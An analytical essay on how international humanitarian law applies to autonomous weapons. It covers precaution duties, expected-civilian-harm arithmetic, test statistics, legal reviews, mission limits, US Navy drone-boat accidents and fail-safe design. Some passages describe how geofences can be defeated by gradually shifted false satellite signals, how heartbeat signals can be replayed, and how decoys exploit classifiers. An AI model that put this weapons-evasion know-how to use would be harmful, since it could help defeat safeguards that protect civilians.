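The ICRC argues that the status of a person or object depends on context and can change within seconds, and that no target profile can include every sign that someone is protected. In the March 2026 edition of its paper, it writes that people cannot delegate judgements about lawfulness to machine processes. But it expects people to make this judgement when they activate the weapon. It does not ask them to look at each target just before the strike, which would mean that the weapon was no longer autonomous. Because the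 judgement comes at activation, the ICRC wants people to use these weapons only against things that will probably still be military objectives when the strike comes, such as warships and military radars.

Jensen holds that Article 57 requires an analysis, not human judgement about each target, and that a machine may one day do that analysis as well as a person or better. He wants the law to aim for the "best application possible" instead of the "best application humanly possible". He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of following the law but should not be an end in itself. Britain told CCW meetings that direct human involvement in every action of a weapon may be neither practical nor desirable, though it wanted human control over the weapon's development and use as a whole.

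Jensen also argues that attackers already rely on checks they have not made themselves. He borrows an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot drops a bomb through bad weather without seeing the target, trusting the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. But a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed that particular target before the flight. When a loitering munition finds a truck that nobody knew about, no person has verified the target. The example therefore shows that several people can share the work of verification, but not that a machine can do the last part alone.

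Jensen's argument from the wording of Article 57 is stronger. The duty falls on people who plan or decide upon attacks, and they have long used instruments such as radar to verify targets. Nothing in the text clearly forbids them from using a classifier in the same way. But they would still have to know whether it was good enough for the task, and Jensen accepts that present technology lacks human-like judgement. He also quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that machine learning needs precisely labelled examples, while the legal terms are vague, perhaps deliberately, so that people can use their judgement. This is a serious problem for a machine that has to judge proportionality, but much less so for one that only has to recognise a tank.

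Whether a check is independent may matter more for the risk of malfunction than whether a human makes it. The case of the two Patriot batteries that reportedly made the same mistake about the F/A-18 suggests this. An operator who sees only the picture from the weapon's own camera may misidentify the target just as the weapon does. A second sensor of a different kind, or a person who has watched the convoy since it left its depot, is more likely to catch the mistake.

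### Choosing the weapon

The duty in Article 57(2)(a)(ii) to choose means and methods that spare civilians is comparative, so a commander must also know something about how the alternatives fail. A remotely piloted drone may have a tired operator, and artillery may scatter shells over a wide area. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same effect. This question is more useful than asking whether the weapon is reliable in general.

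Alternatives can include other kinds of weapons or measures that don't involve weapons. For an air-defence system in a city, Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest considering a cyber operation. For the convoy, they raise the possibility of denying Beta the use of the road. That might spare the drivers, but damage to the canal bridge could cause other harm.

The ICRC warns that technical features, such as a device that deactivates the weapon, do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. A commander with such a device still has to consider, for example, whether it is sensible to launch at dusk.

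Jensen argues that the rule is neutral about technology and so puts no additional limit on autonomous weapons. That seems right, but neutrality also means that a new weapon gets no allowance for being new. A commander who doesn't know its failure rate can't treat the rate as zero while counting every known fault of the older weapon. If a suitable older weapon with a good record is available, ignorance about the new one is a reason to use the older one. If there is no alternative, the comparison is little help, and the commander has to rely on the other duties.

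### Calculating the expected harm

Under the proportionality rule in Article 57(2)(a)(iii), planners must refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. To account for harm from errors, the commander needs to estimate how likely a wrong attack is and how many people it would hurt.

The following figures are invented. A commander wants to send twelve loitering munitions to search a valley for military trucks. Each munition has a 2% chance of attacking a wrong object, and a wrong attack harms three civilians on average. The expected harm from error is:

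12 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.72 civilians

The figure of 0.72 people harmed is an average over many identical missions. If the munitions err independently of each other, the chance that all twelve avoid a wrong attack is 0.98 to the twelfth power, or about 78%. So in roughly one mission in five, at least one munition attacks something it should not.

The commander can then see how different choices change the estimate.

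| Plan | Weapons | Chance of a wrong attack, each | Civilians harmed per wrong attack | Expected harm from error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 12 | 2% | 3 | 0.72 |
| Smaller area that leaves out a village | 12 | 1% | 3 | 0.36 |
| One more hour of searching | 12 | 3% | 3 | 1.08 |
| Four guided bombs instead | 4 | 1% | 8 | 0.32 |

Leaving out the village halves the expected casualties if half of the objects that could confuse the weapon are in the village. Expected casualties would fall further, to 0.12, if the remaining area also had fewer bystanders, so that each wrong attack caused one casualty instead of three.

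If the extra hour is like the hours before it, it adds 0.36 to the expected number of civilians harmed. But suppose parents are collecting children from school during that hour, so it adds two percentage points to each munition's chance of a wrong attack, and each of those attacks harms six people. The hour then adds 1.44, twice the figure for the whole original mission, and brings the total to 2.16. Alpha's commander has a similar problem with the convoy, because cloud is approaching and the road ahead is more populated.

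A comparison that counts only malfunctions can favour the wrong weapon. By that measure, the guided bombs appear to be the best choice, since their expected harm from error is less than half that of the original plan. But they are larger, and if each bomb that hits the correct target still harms 0.2 bystanders on average, that adds about 0.8 and raises the total to about 1.1. The munitions are then the better choice if their small warheads harm nobody when they hit the right trucks.

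If the commander does not know the failure rate, they can calculate the expected harm for a range of rates. At 1% the original plan has an expected harm of 0.36 civilians, and at 10% it has 3.6. If the attack would be clearly proportionate at both ends of the range, the uncertainty does not matter much for this duty. If the harm would be excessive at the upper end, the commander needs better information or a tighter plan. The commander should at least ask whether engineers tested the weapon in a place similar to the target area.

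### What the calculation cannot settle

The law gives no formula for weighing harm to civilians against the destruction of trucks. Destroying the trucks might prevent an offensive, or it might make little difference because the enemy has hundreds more. A figure of 0.72 could be acceptable in the first case and excessive in the second.

It is also unclear whether "expected" has its statistical meaning in law. In ordinary speech, a person who thinks an attack will probably go well does not expect it to kill anyone, even if the average number of deaths is 0.72. A commander could therefore argue that harm with a chance of about one in five is not "expected", but this argument seems weak when the commander knows the rate, since that makes the harm reasonably foreseeable. Some risks are too remote to count, but Article 57 does not set the threshold.

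The average may also not show how bad a failure could be. Suppose the munitions all run the same software, and there is a 2% chance that something in the valley makes all twelve attack wrong objects and a 98% chance that none of them does. The expected harm is still 0.72, but now there is one chance in fifty of harming 36 civilians. A commander might reasonably refuse that mission while accepting one in which the errors are independent. The formula gives the same result for both missions, and it is unclear from the wording of the rule whether a small chance of a disaster deserves extra weight.

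It is also uncertain whether expected harm should be assessed for each munition or for the whole mission. The ICRC treats each engagement of a target as an attack, so a commander would weigh an expected harm of 0.06 civilians per munition against the advantage of destroying one truck. Each mission may look acceptable alone, but a commander who repeats it a hundred times should expect errors to harm about 72 civilians. This cumulative harm is perhaps best considered under the duty of constant care, because that duty applies to operations as a whole.

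The figure of 0.72 leaves out damage to homes and water supplies, which the proportionality rule also covers. It would also leave out wounded soldiers. In another of Persi Paoli and colleagues' scenarios, Alpha attacks trenches in the mountains, where there are no civilians, but in one variant there may be a small military medical post among the trenches. The expected civilian harm could be zero, but the commander would still have to verify that the weapon does not attack the post.

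### Where a known failure rate counts

So far, the failure rate has counted as expected harm and as a reason to choose one weapon over another. It could also count under the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which covers weapons whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. The treaty does not mention failure rates, so it does not settle the question. The ICRC discusses reliability mainly under the ban, but its reasoning on foreseeable harm and on the choice of weapon is also relevant. Jensen relies more on the legal review of new weapons. But that review covers a weapon's normal or expected uses and can't determine whether the weapon is safe at a particular place and time.

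The choice affects whether the attack is lawful. If the hypothetical mission would destroy a large part of the enemy's supplies, 0.72 civilians might not be excessive, so the attack could pass the proportionality test. But the ICRC holds that using a weapon against military vehicles is indiscriminate when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. A chance of about one in five that at least one munition will attack a wrong object could easily meet that description, in which case the military value of the trucks would make no difference.

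There is a good argument that proportionality alone should not govern errors. That rule deals with incidental harm, such as the death of someone standing near a lawful target. A munition that hits a family's truck by mistake has hit no lawful target. If proportionality were the only rule for such mistakes, an attacker could justify more of them by pointing to a more valuable objective. But errors should still count in the proportionality assessment. Otherwise, if the ban did not rule out a weapon, foreseeable deaths from its errors would be ignored in deciding whether an attack was excessive.

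Taken literally, the ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful would forbid any weapon with a known error rate above zero, because an unlikely strike on a civilian truck is still unlawful. It would also forbid ordinary guided bombs, since they sometimes go astray. Elsewhere in the paper, the ICRC asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects. This standard is more workable, but it does not specify how much certainty is reasonable.

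A weapon that is usually accurate but fails unpredictably is harder to assess. Suppose it attacked the right object in 995 of 1,000 trials, and the engineers can't find a pattern in its five errors. With twelve munitions and three casualties per error, the expected harm is 12 × 0.005 × 3, or 0.18 civilians. On proportionality, it looks four times better than the weapon with a 2% error rate. But the estimate of three casualties assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. The engineers have no good reason to think so, and the next error could hit anything from an empty shed to a crowded bus.

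The answer is different for the choice of means, where the weapon with the worse record may be safer in practice if its errors are predictable. If nearly all of the 2% weapon's errors happen when it sees white trucks at dusk, a commander can avoid most of them by launching it at noon. The commander can't take such a precaution with the weapon whose errors are unexplained. This comparison helps only if the commander has both weapons and the attack can wait until noon.

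Under the ban, the user must be able to limit the weapon's effects, and that ability depends on more than the weapon's average accuracy. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user can't understand, predict or explain to "blind firing". It is also reluctant to accept probabilities as a substitute for understanding, at least for complex swarms. Its underlying concern is sound, because 1,000 trials can't show what the weapon will do when it meets something that was not in them, though "blind" seems too strong for a weapon that was right in 995 of them.

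The ban works best if the commander asks how much harm an unforeseen failure could do where the weapon will operate. Even a baffling error can do little harm to civilians if the weapon has a small warhead and flies for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, but over a town the same error could kill anyone within range. A commander who can't establish an upper limit on the harm should not launch the weapon there, however low its average failure rate. If there is a limit, the known failure rate still matters for choosing between weapons and for judging whether the remaining harm would be excessive.

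## Testing the weapon and limiting its mission

A commander's estimate of a weapon's failure rate can be no more reliable than the tests behind it. Before anyone launches the weapon, engineers list the ways it could fail and test for them. Lawyers review the results, and staff officers use the results to set limits on where, when and against what the weapon may be used. The crew has to learn those limits and check that conditions on the day resemble those in the tests.

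### Listing the ways it can fail

Testers mostly find the failures they look for, so they first need a list of possible failures. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to compile this list for teams of humans and machines while engineers are still designing the system. An analyst draws a diagram of what the person and the machine each observe, decide and do, and marks every point where information or an order passes between them. At each of these points, the analyst asks what could go wrong, then traces the causes backwards and the effects forwards through the diagram.

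Some of the questions are about the machine, and the rest are about the person, who may rely on the machine for things its designers never intended or stop paying attention to it. The examples below, which apply these questions to a loitering munition, are invented.

| Property | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the response acceptable for this kind of input? | The software recognises most tanks, but few tanks under camouflage nets |
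| Bias | Do the bad responses follow a pattern? | Most wrong attacks are on vehicles with roof racks |
| Variability | Does the same input always get the same response? | Two passes over one parked truck produce two classifications |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the response a lot? | A patch of mud turns a bus into an "armoured vehicle" |
| Uncertainty | Does the system allow for doubtful inputs and report its own doubt? | The screen shows "tank" when the match barely passed the threshold |
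| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually at the edge of the design conditions? | Light rain makes no difference, but heavy rain makes the classifications worthless |

Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on an imaginary air traffic control system that recommends landing sequences. One failure is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. They trace it back to unusual data and to a sequence that keeps changing when the inputs change slightly. They also trace it forward to its effects on controllers, who might start ignoring the system or follow advice they do not understand. An air-defence crew could react either way to a confusing display. Larwood and colleagues do not test whether analysts find more failures with this method than with older ones, and they do not claim that their list is complete.

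### Uncrewed boats in US Navy tests

In June 2025, an accident occurred off California while Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones quickly, was testing software on small self-driving boats called GARCs. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces an account of the accident from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Support boats were towing the drones out to sea with their autonomous mode off. The accident began when an operator on the dock mistakenly sent one drone a command that released the safety lock on that mode.

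In autonomous mode, the drone had to stay 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat. It sped off, swerved back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it. The towboat's captain, who had no way to take control of the drone, fell into the water, and the drone turned and came towards him at speed. Another captain steered his boat between the drone and the man while a third boat picked him up, ending the incident after about three minutes.

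Afterwards, the boats got a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of the current mode. The safety investigation blamed the operator's slip. In August 2025, Reuters cited one anonymous source for a broader explanation that included software failures and poor communication between the boat's own systems and the external autonomy software. Both accounts may be right, since the slip explains why the autonomous mode came on but not why the drone headed for a man in the water, which Manson writes remains unclear.

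An analyst who went through every message between dock and boat might have asked what would happen if someone sent the unlocking command during a tow. The danger came from combining the 80-metre rule, which was sensible on the open sea, with a tow rope, which was sensible in harbour. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends adapting the Pentagon's test safety rules to autonomous systems, partly because they pose a different risk to human life than crewed systems do. That is reasonable, as long as the new rules protect the people working nearby.

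Two other tests went wrong because boats stopped. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* said the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats in May 2025 when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a hazard to other vessels. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at over a dozen. Personnel were still towing boats ashore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned that people could die if nobody corrected the software. Reuters reported that in July one boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. Testers therefore also need to check whether stopping is safe in a crowded place.

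The boats in May ran software from Anduril, an American defence company. According to Chomsky's summary in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company told the press that it had fixed the fault before testing resumed, and that the reported failures were a small part of thousands of tests a year. It has a point, since tests are meant to find faults and successful ones seldom make the news. But those tests covered different products and software versions, so they cannot be counted together as one large test of any particular weapon.

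These accidents provide no evidence about how well the software recognises targets. Replicator's managers were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on uncrewed boats. However, Sandboxx's *Navy used reconnaissance sea drones to sink 820 foot warship* (2026) reports that by the 2026 RIMPAC exercise, the Navy was using GARCs with Anduril's software as armed attack drones against a retired warship. Once a boat carries explosives, an accidental change of mode could kill everyone on the boat towing it.

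### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a weapon completes 300 independent trials without a wrong attack. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^300. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a weapon makes no errors in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1%, or roughly three divided by the number of trials. This means that a weapon with an error rate of 1% or more would have had at most about a 5% chance of passing, which is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. At a 1% error rate, 1,000 later attacks would include about ten wrong ones on average. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

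Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. A single wrong attack in the original 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. If engineers then repaired the fault, they could not discard the failure and count the other 299 trials, because those trials tested a different program. Anduril says it fixed a software problem in the launch tube of its Altius drone and that the drone flew successfully two days later. Statistically, one clean flight rules out only failure rates above 95%. The engineers' understanding of the cause is much better evidence that the repair worked.

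The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers fly 30 trials at each of ten sites, and the weapon's errors depend entirely on the site, they have ten independent results instead of 300, and the upper bound is 26%. The bothe failures in the May test were linked in this way. Over a dozen boats idled in one exercise, which Anduril attributes to a software fault, so counting each boat as a separate trial would be misleading.

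Testers also need to count how often the weapon mistakes civilian objects for military ones. If they show it 300 tanks and it attacks them all, they still don't know whether it would attack a tractor. Even a low error rate can make a large share of attacks wrong if most of the objects the weapon encounters are civilian. Suppose other trials show that it recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for military ones. If it encounters 10 military and 300 civilian trucks, and has enough munitions, it will on average attack nine military trucks and three civilian ones, so a quarter of its attacks will be wrong.

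### When the war differs from the tests

The 1% bound applies only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. If 15 of the 300 trials took place in fog, the bound for a foggy day is 18%, because only those 15 clean results are relevant. If none did, the trials set no bound for fog. Differences in terrain can cause the same problem, and so can civilians, who may behave differently in war from drivers on a test range. Families fleeing at night may drive in convoy, without lights, and with so much luggage on the roof that the car's outline changes.

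Enemy deception is worse than bad weather, because the enemy looks for conditions in which the weapon fails and will quickly make wide use of a decoy that works. Anduril acknowledges that heavy jamming early in the war in Ukraine left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15%. Missing a target is different from attacking the wrong object, but the figure shows that good results on a range without jamming may be a poor guide to performance in combat. More trials on the same range would narrow the bound on the weapon's error rate only for the conditions tested, which the enemy has already changed.

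*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), concludes that nobody can test a system in all operating conditions, and that testing must continue after troops receive it. CNAS adds that a system's results on technical measures may not match its performance in operations. For example, a program's score on a set of photographs may not predict how often a drone running that program attacks the wrong truck.

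The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of autonomous systems, which are meant to show how a weapon performs in realistic use. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests that guide development, and in September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) issued another guidebook specifically on autonomous systems. However, the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the necessary techniques and tools as "still emerging".

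There are also too few people to check the tests. In 2025 the Pentagon cut nearly 100 civilian posts at its independent office for operational testing. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some of the remaining staff oversee weapons outside their expertise, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the GAO also found the office may not keep up with the drive to field weapons faster. These findings cover weapons in general. Commanders who rely on test reports could be misled, because a report may list no faults only because nobody looked for them.

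Anduril defends fielding weapons quickly by arguing that an "85 percent solution" now is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. Whether that is true depends on what happens in the other 15% of cases. Troops can tolerate a drone that fails to take off 15% of the time, but they should not have one that attacks the wrong vehicle that often.

### The legal review

Article 36 requires a review during the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon, so lawyers can ask for particular tests before the state has paid for the finished product. They need to know which objects the weapon attacked by mistake, under what conditions, and what the testers left out. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac conclude that lawful use requires people to foresee a weapon's effects, limit them, and trace them back to those responsible. Reviewers could therefore refuse to approve a weapon that keeps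 no record of its attacks.

The treaty does not specify how much uncertainty reviewers may accept, and Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac leave states to work out how a review should assess unpredictability. A sensible reviewer would approve the weapon only for uses that the test evidence supports. If every trial was in the desert by day, the approval could cover only attacks on armoured vehicles in the desert by day. Using the weapon in a town would then require new tests and another review.

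A software update can also make a new review necessary, because the updated weapon is no longer the one that was tested. Article 36 does not mention updates. A reasonable rule is to repeat the review if a change could affect what the weapon attacks, where it goes or when it stops. New training data for the classifier would require a new review, but correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would not. It is safer to require engineers to show that a change is harmless than to assume it, since even a small change to a clock or a map can extend a mission.

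When a weapon learns in the field, its software changes without review. Armed forces can avoid this by switching learning off during missions, collecting the data, and retraining and testing the software at base, but this takes time, and the enemy may change its jamming every few weeks. Engineers can save time by running the same fixed set of trials on every new version, which would catch many recurring faults. But they cannot claim the 1% bound for the new version unless they repeat all 300 trials.

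### Limits on the mission

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends limits on the targets, duration, area and effects of an attack, and measures to keep civilians away. It argues that such limits can partly make up for a weapon's unpredictability. A written order doesn't constrain the weapon by itself, so the crew also has to program the limits into it or have another way to enforce them.

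Few civilian vehicles resemble tanks, so limiting the targets to tanks makes the weapon less likely to confuse similar objects. However, the weapon will then fly past supply trucks, which may matter more than the tanks, and the enemy can disguise a tank once it knows the target profile. Staff set the limit too broadly when they write "military vehicles" in the order and load a profile that fits any large vehicle with six wheels. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also too broad, and a descending Tornado aircraft met them. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues write that weapons used against people may need stricter limits for ethical reasons.

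A boundary around the search area keeps the drone over ground that its users have studied, even if the search software fails. False navigation signals can still lead the drone outside the boundary, so the boundary needs a margin. If the drone's position can be wrong by 300 metres and its warhead can injure people 150 metres away, the boundary should be at least 450 metres from the nearest house. The mission order must also cover the drone's route to and from the area. With these limits, the attacker will miss some targets, such as mobile missile launchers that drive out of the area.

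A time limit mainly keeps the weapon from acting on outdated information. The staff should base it on how long their information about the area will stay accurate, though they may be tempted to use the battery life instead. If a market opens at eight, a drone with enough battery to fly until nine should still stop before eight. The operator also needs to know when the clock starts. If the drone takes 40 minutes to reach the area and the software starts counting only then, an operator who meant to set one hour from launch will get an hour and forty minutes. With a short limit, some drones will find no target, and the attacker will have to send more.

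Limiting both the area and the duration of a mission reduces the expected number of wrong attacks more than limiting either alone. Suppose a drone encounters two civilian vehicles per square kilometre every hour. Over 10 square kilometres and three hours it encounters 60, and with a 1% chance of a wrong attack on each, the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.6. Halving both the area and the time leaves 15 vehicles and an expected 0.15 wrong attacks. But these figures assume that the error rate stays at 1%. If the weather raises it to 20%, the expected number of wrong attacks is three even on the smaller mission.

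A cap on the number of attacks works even when nobody knows the error rate. With a cap of two, a weapon cannot make more than two wrong attacks, however badly its software fails. Commanders can apply the same idea to a group by launching in stages. In the invented mission with twelve munitions, a shared fault could make all of them attack wrong objects and harm 36 civilians. A commander who launches two and checks what they hit before sending the other ten would limit the harm from that fault to six civilians. Launching in stages sacrifices surprise, however, and the enemy may scatter after the first strike. A cap for the whole group also fails if each weapon counts only its own attacks, because twelve weapons with a limit of two can still attack 24 times.

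Keeping civilians out of the area does the most to prevent civilian deaths, because it helps against almost every kind of error. In the example with 300 civilian trucks, closing the road to 90% of them would reduce the expected number of wrong attacks from three to 0.3. Attackers can choose remote areas, fence off a base or warn people to leave. But they lose surprise when they give a warning, and a strict rule that civilians must be absent would rule out most fighting in cities. The most dangerous mistake is to treat an area as empty because its inhabitants were told to go. The law still protects those who stay because they are too old or ill to leave and those who come back for food or animals.

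### The crew and the conditions of the day

The crew needs to know these limits and the reasons for them. Someone who knows that the weapon was never tested in snow will understand why snow cancels the mission. Training should include false targets and sudden changes of mode, so the crew learns when to trust the machine. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the recommendations they accept. An operator who accepts every recommendation may have stopped checking them.

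On the day of use, the crew compares the conditions with those in the test record. A system's operational design domain is the range of conditions engineers designed it for. Larwood and colleagues warn that it can be hard to detect when a system reaches the edge of this domain, and that checking whether engineers have defined the domain correctly is an open research problem. They suggest a safety margin. If the weapon passed its tests in winds of up to 40 kilometres an hour, for example, the crew might stop using it at 30, but a margin doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought to measure.

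A commander could use the following checklist. Launch is a "go" only if every answer is yes, and "we don't know" counts as no.

1. Has the software version now in the weapon passed its tests and legal review?
2. Does that review cover this kind of target in this kind of place?
3. Did the tests include today's terrain, weather, light and civilian traffic, and the enemy's current jamming and decoys?
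4. Can the commander be reasonably certain that nothing unlawful to attack in the area will match the target profile?
5. Is the boundary far enough from civilians to allow for navigation errors and the reach of the warhead?
6. Will the information about the area stay reliable until the last possible attack?
7. Is there a cap on attacks for the whole mission, and has the commander judged the worst harm they could do?
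8. Does the crew know which mode the weapon is in, what each command does, and what the weapon will do if contact is lost?
9. Has the commander ruled out safer ways to achieve the same result?

The crew of a ship's defensive gun must answer the nine questions before switching the gun to automatic, because they won't have time once a missile is approaching. They must answer them again when the ship moves from the open sea into a busy strait. The third question will be the hardest to answer, because no test programme can cover every new decoy. A commander might reasonably accept some doubt about it, but only if the worst harm considered under the seventh question is small.

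## Devices that stop the weapon without a human

Even a careful commander can misjudge the conditions, and once the weapon is flying, it may be out of radio range or too fast for anyone to stop. Engineers therefore build in automatic safeguards. Each has a trigger, such as a clock reaching zero, and a response, such as holding fire. A safeguard fails if its trigger or response doesn't work, or if the response works but makes matters worse. The examples and figures below are invented unless a source is given.

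### Boundaries and timers

A geofence is a geographic boundary that the crew programs into the weapon. The weapon calculates its position several times a second, usually from satellite signals, and compares it with the boundary. It turns back near the edge, and if it still crosses, it loses permission to attack. The software must also check the aim point, because a drone inside the boundary can dive at a truck outside it.

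A geofence doesn't work if the weapon's position reading is wrong. Besides satellite navigation, many drones could carry inertial navigation, which tracks the drone's turns and accelerations and needs no outside signals. If the two positions differ by more than, say, 200 metres, the drone can treat its location as unknown and hold fire. But inertial errors grow with time, so designers often use satellite data to correct them. An enemy who sends false satellite signals and shifts them slowly enough may then shift both computed positions while keeping the difference under 200 metres.

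Timers are simpler, since a clock works without outside signals, but they can still fail if a brief power cut resets the clock. Designers must also decide what the drone does if time runs out just before impact. It may crash somewhere nobody has checked if it breaks off, but carrying on means attacking after its limit. One solution is to forbid new dives in the last minute, so that any dive ends before the information behind the mission is out of date.

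### Holding fire when in doubt

A weapon that recognises targets usually scores how well each object matches the target profile, and attacks only if the score is above a threshold. Suppose testers show it 100 military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones. With a threshold of 0.80, it attacks 90 military trucks and ten civilian ones. With a threshold of 0.95, it attacks 60 military trucks and two civilian ones, so it makes eight fewer wrong attacks but misses 30 more targets.

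A score of 0.95 does not necessarily mean a 95% probability that the label is right. Labels with that score may be right 95% of the time in the trials and much less often in snow. If the software can only label objects as tanks, trucks or cars, it may also give a combine harvester a high score as a tank, because that is the closest match. The rule therefore helps when an ambiguous object gets a low score, but not when a wrong label gets a high score, which is what a good decoy is designed to cause.

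Repeated checks can undermine a strict threshold. Suppose a weapon examines ten images a second and attacks at the first match, and each image of a harmless car has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a false match. If the errors are independent, the chance that the weapon attacks the car within 100 seconds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Requiring 20 matches in a row would almost eliminate attacks caused by these random errors, but it would do little to protect a car that looks like a military vehicle in every image.

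### When the radio link goes silent

A weapon can detect a lost link by listening for a heartbeat, a regular signal from its operators. If no heartbeat arrives for a set time, the weapon follows its lost-link rule. A limit of five seconds may be too short, because a hill can block the signal for that long, but in 30 seconds a drone flying at 50 metres a second travels 1.5 kilometres. Each heartbeat also needs a new code. Otherwise, an enemy could record the signal and replay it to prevent the weapon from detecting the lost link.

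Under the rule, a drone might climb until it regains the signal, circle without attacking, return to base, land, destroy itself or continue the mission. All of these can go wrong. A drone returning to base has to navigate, and an enemy who jams the radio link may also be jamming satellite navigation signals. The return flight could also cross a town or lead the enemy to the launch site. A drone that circles will eventually run out of power. The crew therefore has to choose the response for each mission and check it against a map.

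### There is no universal safe state

Stopping is safe for many machines, but it was not for the US Navy boats that idled in the middle of an exercise. The problem is worse for weapons that carry explosives or protect people.

| Weapon | If it simply stops | A less dangerous response | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition over a town | It falls on the town, perhaps with a live warhead | Make the warhead safe, fly to an empty area and explode there | It may lack the power or navigation to reach the area |
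| Sentry gun at a base | It holds fire | Lock the trigger and the barrel, and alert the guards | Attackers may come through the gap |
| Armed underwater vehicle | It sinks, or drifts like a loose mine | Make the warhead safe, then surface or settle at a recorded place | A ship may hit it, or the enemy may recover it |
| Missile-defence battery under attack | Missiles reach the people it protects | Keep firing at ballistic missiles, but not at possible aircraft | A sensor fault may make an aircraft look like a missile |

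If the loitering munition heads for the empty area and makes its warhead safe only on arrival, an engine failure on the way could drop a live warhead on a street. Self-destruction is probably the worst choice over the town, but it might be the best over a battlefield, where an unexploded warhead could kill a farmer a year later.

A sentry gun is the autonomous weapon most like an ordinary machine that is safe when switched off, because most of the danger to civilians ends when it stops firing. But stopping it leaves the soldiers behind it unprotected, and an enemy who learns what triggers the stop can use it to get in. Once stopped, the gun must stay off until a person resets it. Otherwise, if a blown fuse stops the gun, it could start searching for targets as soon as a technician replaces the fuse, while the technician is still standing in front of it.

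Radio hardly works under water, so an underwater vehicle is out of contact for most of a normal mission. UNIDIR notes that operators may give such vehicles considerable freedom for this reason. A rule that stopped the vehicle whenever it lost contact would stop every mission, so these vehicles need another trigger, such as a clock that ends the mission if the vehicle fails to make contact at an agreed time.

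Stopping a missile-defence battery may let missiles hit a city, but leaving it running may lead it to shoot down an airliner. Designers can reduce this conflict by letting the battery keep firing only at ballistic missiles, which follow much steeper and faster paths than airliners. However, Patriot's false track in 2003 was of a ballistic missile, so this rule would still have let the battery fire.

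An interceptor in flight needs its own safe state. To avoid a repeat of the F/A-18 shootdown as Hawley describes it, an interceptor could destroy itself at high altitude if the object ahead does not move like the missile it was launched to intercept. Its designers would have to accept that it will sometimes destroy itself when a real missile swerves.

### Weapons that outlive their users' control

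States faced a similar problem with naval mines. Both sides used contact mines without restriction in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and this led states to adopt Hague Convention VIII in 1907, according to *Legal Characterization of LAMS*, a legal article on autonomous maritime weapons. According to the convention's preamble, as published by the U.S. State Department, states could not yet forbid the mines, so they decided to restrict them.

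Article 1 bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so when they miss. In each case, the event that makes the weapon a danger to bystanders must also lead to its becoming harmless. For anchored mines, Article 3 also requires states to take "every possible precaution" to protect peaceful shipping and to do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time.

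Chatham House summarises the rule on drifting mines as requiring them to become harmless within one hour of being laid. The treaty counts the hour from when the state that laid the mine loses control of it. These are usually the same moment, because the state typically has no control over a drifting mine after laying it. For a weapon with a radio link, they could be hours apart. If the hour began at launch, a drone on a three-hour mission would become harmless while its operators were still in contact with it. Under the treaty's wording, a comparable time limit would start only when they lost contact.

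The 1907 Hague Convention VIII is only an analogy here, because it covers only automatic contact mines and torpedoes. It also had large loopholes. States without suitable mines had to convert their stocks only "as soon as possible", and the rules bound the parties only if every state in the war had joined. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war, although it has influenced customary law on sea mines.

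States later agreed on figures for land mines in *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, which is part of the CCW. The protocol distinguishes three devices. Self-destruction destroys the munition automatically. Self-neutralisation makes it inoperable but leaves it in one piece. Self-deactivation makes it inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted.

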